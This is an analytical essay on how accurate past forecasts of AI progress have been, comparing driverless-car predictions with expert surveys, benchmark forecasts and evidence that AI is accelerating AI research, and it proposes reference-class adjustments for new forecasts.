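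Truck driving is the task closest to what the carmakers promised, and the AI researchers were more cautious about it than the carmakers. They gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible by 2027, one of the few cases where both wordings of the question produced the same date. The industry experts in McKinsey's latest survey expect driverless trucks at large scale in 2032, but large-scale use is a harder test than feasibility.

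### Was the 2016 panel good or lucky?

Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been done by February 2023, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. When he lengthened every forecast wait by half, a change that would have made carmakers' predictions more accurate, the score worsened to about 0.26. Shortening the waits by the same factor worsened it to 0.29.

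However, someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. The researchers were right about the amount of progress but not very good at predicting which tasks would be done. They did have some idea, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31.

Alexander reached a similar verdict, with six dates too early and six too late. He used only the answers of the people who had named years, so he credits the panel with getting the history essay exactly right. Scorers also disagree about outcomes. Levermore did not count the essay, and he changed his mind about the video game *StarCraft* after a reader provided sources in the discussion of his results, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

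AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same wording and mostly new people, and this time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the panel expected. For eight of them, the panel had given less than a 10% chance of that happening so soon. ChatGPT did five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years. The panel expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019.

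Over those six years, the typical forecast date slipped by three years. Alexander suspects that researchers tend to say "five to ten years" about any problem that seems hard but solvable, whatever the year. In 2016 that habit happened to produce the right dates, so the first panel's success looks partly like luck.

The division between digital and physical tasks only partly matches which AI milestones came early and which came late. Robots were late to fold laundry, as the division would suggest, but the *Angry Birds* milestone came even later, though the game is entirely digital. Levermore found that text and programming milestones came earlier than forecast, while games and robotics milestones came later. Differences in effort probably explain some of this, because a company can sell a program that writes code more easily than one that plays *Angry Birds*.

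### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts about benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, are easier to judge than forecasts about writing "good enough for a bestseller". In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the forecasters expected about 13% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, an exam covering subjects from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely. Their two forecasts about recognising images and video were closer.

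The forecasting website limited how wide a range people could enter, and one participant wrote in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that this might explain the miss on MMLU, but not the one on MATH. A year later, in the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a forecaster reported skipping an MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders who forecast benchmarks are sometimes predicting results that a company already has.

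A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters" with outstanding records on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
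|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in physical technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable power to be much cheaper than it was. The tournament is better evidence than the 2016 survey for a split between digital and physical progress, because its forecasters erred in opposite directions on the two.

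People who already expected rapid progress did better. In a survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a hacking test (62% against 82%). They also expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

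Todd's audit of the 18 months to October 2026 found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. On its face, that ratio is no better than the carmakers' median of at least 2, but the delay was at most a year. Todd has argued since March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a position to defend. He also reports his own wrong forecasts, including one of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026.

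The worst miss in Todd's audit was a December 2024 forecast by more than 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. If the September 2026 solution holds up, it took less than two years, about 6% of the predicted time.

*2025 in AI predictions* reviewed notable public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI's abilities, though it warns that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make such predictions. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more cautious. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now.

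Forecasts about AI can now go badly out of date within months. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest section, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the news outlet QbitAI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier.

### How far the researchers' own dates have moved

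The researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 49 people who had also answered in 2016 and a group of new respondents, whose combined forecast was 2060. The date then moved sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
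|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

RAND's April 2026 review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), found that forecasts made by other methods had also moved to earlier dates. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition of general AI is easier to meet than the survey's. In 2020, a model by Cotra based on the computing power needed to match a human brain gave a date of about 2050, and later versions with newer data give about 2030. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

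Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. It is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters are reacting to the same new models and often read one another. The review acknowledges that nobody has a track record of predicting general AI, since it has not arrived yet, and that past forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked.

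The review also misreads the 69-year gap between the two dates in the 2023 survey. Both dates are forecasts of capability. On the "every job" question, about full automation of labour, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report of that survey, treats the gap as an effect of wording. The review says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap a rough estimate of how long businesses take to adopt a technology. The researchers have not said how long deployment would take.

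## Whether the driverless car is a good guide to advanced AI timelines

Andrej Karpathy says that many of his intuitions about AI come from the five years he spent on self-driving at Tesla. In October 2025 he told Patel that it would take about a decade before anyone would hire an AI agent (a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own) in place of an employee or an intern. When Paul Christiano conceded his bets on driverless cars in July 2023, he decided that their history should change his view of AI only a little. He gave about a 30% chance that transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, would arrive by July 2033.

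The two forecasts are compatible, since someone who expects working agents around 2035 might well give them a 30% chance of arriving by 2033. But Karpathy and Christiano disagree about whether slow progress on driverless cars is evidence about AI in general or only about one machine that is unusually difficult to build.

### Mistakes that can be caught

Karpathy expects his "march of nines" to apply to software too. Patel raised the usual objection, that a human driver makes a serious mistake about once every seven years and few other jobs require that reliability. Karpathy replied that commercial software does, because one error can expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people.

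Christiano thinks driving is the exception. Most driving is easy, and the hard part is avoiding failure in the rare difficult moments, with no chance to check or redo a decision. A software engineer, by contrast, can write tests, run them and try again.

Suppose an agent gets a programming task right 80% of the time. If tests catch every wrong answer and the agent makes a fresh attempt each time, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Real tests are worse than that. If they miss one wrong answer in ten, and the agent keeps trying until an answer passes, the share of wrong answers it hands over is:

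(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82 = 2.4%

That is eight times better than 20%, but more attempts can't improve it, because the remaining errors are the ones the tests miss. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a task once will also probably misunderstand it again. So Christiano is right about work with good tests, while Karpathy is right about errors that tests rarely catch, such as security holes.

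In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, also discussed the consequences of mistakes. Narayanan said that AI tools that research a question and write a report had proved more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a flawed report does the user little harm, while a shopping agent acts in the real world and its errors are expensive.

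### Whether driving is an easy problem

Christiano doubts the common assumption that driving is simple for an AI compared with engineering or science. On that assumption, the slow arrival of driverless cars would mean that AI scientists must be decades away. But evolution made humans excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so a skill that feels easy to us may be as hard to automate as research, or harder. This idea, called Moravec's paradox, predates the delays in driverless cars. Christiano notes that the opposite view, that science is hard and perception probably easy, was somewhat common in the middle of the twentieth century but had gone out of fashion well before 2016.

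Events since 2023 support him. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, while a car that can drive anywhere was still far off.

Patel raised with Karpathy three other differences between driverless cars and AI models. Much of the work on driverless cars went into teaching them to recognise what they saw, but general-purpose models now learn much of this in training, so putting one into a new job might be like taking a working driverless car to a new city. A model doing office work can also be larger than a car's software, because it doesn't have to react instantly. Finally, copying a model costs little compared with building another robotaxi.

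Karpathy was unsure about the first point, because the models still have many gaps. He largely accepted the other two, and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. This concession removes many office tasks from the comparison. But even if Patel is right that new jobs are like new cities, AI may not spread to them quickly, since Waymo needed more than five years to expand from one metropolitan area to ten.

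### Coding agents a year later

Karpathy also argued from his own work. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a simple version of ChatGPT from start to finish. Agents had helped with routine parts, and with rewriting one component in an unfamiliar programming language, where he had tests and a version he understood. He called them "not net useful" on the core of the project. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight chips synchronised, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. He thought they were bad at writing code that nobody had written before. Building new AI models requires that kind of code, so this was one reason his timelines were longer than other people's.

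His evidence went out of date quickly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed software developers down, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described new data suggesting that later models sped them up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

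The narrower claim about new code has held up better. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff studied Anthropic's research from the inside in autumn 2026 and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

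Nobody can check Karpathy's ten-year forecast until 2035. He told Patel that it was a rough average of his intuitions after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. A project he worked on in OpenAI's early years may be a better precedent than the driverless car. It was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks it was so premature that nobody should have been working on it, because it had no language model underneath. Today's agents do the same kind of thing using a language model. A field can therefore make almost no progress for years and then move fast once it has the missing ingredient, rather than advancing steadily.

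### How quickly people adopt AI

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform the economy, but expect this to take decades. In his slides on their argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: new methods (such as language models), products built on them (such as AI code editors), early adoption, and the adaptation of people and organisations. The first three correspond roughly to capability, deployment and adoption, and the fourth follows them.

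They base their expectation of delay partly on driverless cars. An AI product has to learn from failures in real situations. Much of that learning can happen only inside real organisations, where people are reluctant to be guinea pigs. Narayanan calls this a speed limit that the outside world puts on AI.

The driverless car has been a very poor guide to the early adoption of chatbots and coding tools. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, a fifteenfold rise over two years. In the first part of 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. By comparison, the world's robotaxi fleet a little more than doubled during 2025, and Waymo's rides in California grew by about half in the year to September 2026.

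On depth of use, O'Reilly quotes Narayanan discussing figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using its more capable reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan concluded that the bottleneck is learning new skills and changing how people work. So far, economic data fit his view better than AI revenue does, since AI has had little visible effect on GDP or employment.

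*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies, or normal. Cotra's objection bears more directly on timelines. The most cautious adopters, such as medicine and law, determine when AI takes over the last job, but the fastest adopters could cause the first drastic consequences. AI companies can use AI for their own research without persuading a hospital or a regulator, so capability could advance quickly while adoption elsewhere stayed slow.

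### Multiplying the steps

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%, a much lower estimate than any of these people gave. They broke the event into ten steps that all had to succeed, and estimated the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They gave 60% to finding the right algorithms, 40% to AI learning tasks quickly enough, and 16% to running costs falling far enough. They put the chance of completing the first five steps at about 1%. The other five steps covered events that might derail the whole process, and they put the chance of avoiding all of these at 38%. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%.

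The pair used driverless cars as evidence for their second step. In a reply to Christiano, one of them pointed out that the cars were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite enormous investment. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself because it can simulate the board perfectly and determine who won. Simulated streets are imperfect, and finding out what causes a real collision is expensive, so more chips do not solve the problem.

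Critics call the weakness of such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and multiplied the probabilities of surviving each to get a tiny overall chance. After Trump had survived four, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to survive the rest.

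The effect on a ten-step forecast can be large. If every step has an 80% chance, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If success at the first step shows that the problem is easier than expected, and raises each of the others to 95%, the product is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or 50%. Someone who is reluctant to put any step above 80% will get a low answer from a long list, whatever the subject.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities and that their critics simply disagreed about the numbers. The arithmetic is valid, but Christiano also objected that the steps can compensate for each other. Algorithms much better than the brain's would need less computing power, so a large enough advance in software might make up for a shortfall in hardware. AI might also take another route, such as automating research first and then using it to solve the problems of robots. Other critics noticed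 that, on the pair's own numbers, if the first five steps succeeded at all, they would probably do so shortly before 2043. That would leave little time for a derailment, so a 62% chance of one looks too high.

The 0.4% estimate is also narrower than it seems. It is the probability of AI that can do nearly any human task, including physical work, cheaply and at scale, so it is mainly a forecast of deployment. A low value is only weak evidence about when AI will be able to do research.

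### What the people building it believe

People working on driverless cars told Christiano that a 30% chance of ten cities by July 2023 was too high, while the general AI researchers he most respected thought that 30% by July 2033 was too low. He had also studied AI for thousands of hours, far longer than he had studied cars.

This is evidence for shorter timelines, but it should be discounted because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and Christiano picked researchers whose judgement he already trusted. Some of the optimists also have a commercial interest in AI. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect general AI within one to four years, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Anthropic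 predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside analyst put the probability of this at about 6%. The analyst gave the company some credit for making a prediction but wished it had been more precise.

Carmakers also announced near dates for driverless cars, but careful outsiders such as Kalra and Paddock mostly found reasons to expect a longer wait. When METR's staff got access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026, they moved towards the insiders' view. They had not expected a substantial speed-up in research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs its own successors. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year.

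### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike driverless cars, AI now helps people design better versions of itself. If that help is large enough, progress will speed up, and forecasts that assume the old pace will predict advanced AI too late.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal test scores, computing budgets and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

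*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave speed-up estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

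The 80% is the weakest of these figures. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more of it. One model treats software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If AI doubled the labour and Anthropic doubled the computing power to match, progress would double:

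2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

The extra labour alone would have made progress only 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, which accounts for a little under half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. METR's figure could still be fair in a looser sense, since a company might not have bought the extra chips had AI not made them worth buying. For forecasting, the total speed-up matters more than AI's share of it, but if computing power caused half of it, the speed-up will last only while the company can keep buying more.

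Narayanan told Cotra it would be "really strong evidence" against his view that progress will be gradual if he saw inside the AI companies that AI systems had quickly reached the level of team leaders, made procurement decisions and moved large sums of money. METR's findings fall short of that, but perhaps not by much. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

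A doubling on benchmarks need not mean a doubling on other tasks. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, where testing and retrying work best, and the best models are running out of room to improve on them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from later that month, adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

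### Adjusting a three-year forecast

Suppose the head of an AI company forecasts in December 2026 that some advance will arrive in December 2029, which is within the one-to-four-year range that Sarma and colleagues describe. A reader who uses driverless cars as the reference class can multiply the three-year wait by an overrun ratio. The table does this with Christiano's ratio of 1.4 for his ten cities and the median ratio of at least 2 for the companies' promises. For contrast, it also uses the ratios for two tasks from the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

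| Past forecast | Overrun ratio | Adjusted wait | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's ten cities | 1.4 | 4.2 years | Early 2031 |
| Company promises about driverless cars | At least 2 | At least 6 years | December 2032 or later |
| AI researchers on simple Python code and history essays | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.8 to 2.1 years | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

The ratio applies to the full time between the forecast and the predicted date. If the company head had made the same three-year forecast in December 2024, for December 2027, a ratio of 2 would give December 2030. Someone who doubled only the year remaining in December 2026 would get December 2028.

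The ratios in the first two rows, 1.4 and 2, suit advances that depend on the physical world, because they include the time that companies spent building fleets, moving into new cities, satisfying regulators and finding out what their cars did on real roads. An AI model that proves a theorem or writes a program needs none of that. For text, code and mathematics, at least, AI researchers' forecasts of new capabilities have often been too late, and when Levermore lengthened all the waits in the 2016 survey by half, the forecasts became less accurate. But the two tasks in the last row are among those that AI managed earlier than researchers expected, so they don't justify shortening every AI forecast by a third.

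Faster research could cancel the adjustment. If the company head has underestimated the work as badly as the carmakers did, the advance needs six years of research at the old pace. That work would take 3.2 years at 1.9 times the old pace, making the original forecast nearly right, and 4.3 years at 1.4 times. This correction is valid only if the forecast assumed the old pace. Many present forecasts already allow for AI speeding up research, so correcting them for it would count the same effect twice. The correction also applies only to research, not to other delays such as the time a city takes to grant a permit.

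### Which past cases fit which forecasts

A single adjustment for "AI" is bound to be wrong for something, because forecasts about it cover such different events.

| Subject of the forecast | Closest past cases | Adjustment to the forecast wait |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on digital tasks | Researchers' forecasts of milestones and benchmark scores | None, or a shorter wait |
| Use at work | Chatbots for first use; sensors and software that organisations bought but barely used for deeper change | None for first use; double or more for deeper change |
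| Robots | Laundry folding; cars that can drive anywhere | Double or more |
| Regulated services | Robotaxis | 1.4 to 2 times for a few places; much longer for everywhere |

Forecast timelines for AI capabilities should be extended least for tasks where a computer can check the answer, as with code and proofs. The case for a small extension is weaker for work that takes months to judge, such as running a company, because there are no tests or quick retries and few past forecasts covered anything similar.

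Forecasters of AI use at work have to say how much use they mean. Employees can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but no carmaker could introduce driverless cars that quickly. Reorganising a firm around AI is closer to what Indian cities attempted with their control rooms, where buying the equipment was the easy part. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for this kind of reorganisation. It is weaker for software companies, whose staff already work on computers, can test the results and have been quick to pay for AI.

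Robots are the most natural match for the driverless car because they also have to see, move and avoid hurting people, and each failure has consequences. Better general-purpose models may shorten the work on perception, as Patel expects, but someone still has to build and repair every machine. Laundry folding, one of the few robot tasks in the 2016 survey, also came later than the researchers expected.

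Robotaxis offer a rough pattern for medicine, law and other services that need permission. A company opens in one place under tight limits, keeps staff in the background, and expands over years. Public resistance may matter as well. Karpathy asks what the equivalent will be of the traffic cones that protesters put on driverless cars to stop them, and who will bear the legal liability and provide the insurance. He gives no dates, but none of these issues depends on how capable the model is.

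Some forecasts mix several of these subjects, and the slowest part determines the date. "AI will do most jobs by 2030" requires capability, robots, permission and willing employers. In medicine, "AI will diagnose patients as accurately as a family doctor by 2029" is a capability forecast, and a driverless-car ratio is of little use for it. "AI will treat patients without a doctor by 2029" adds the obstacles that kept Waymo in the suburbs of Phoenix, so doubling the forecast wait would be a sensible starting point.
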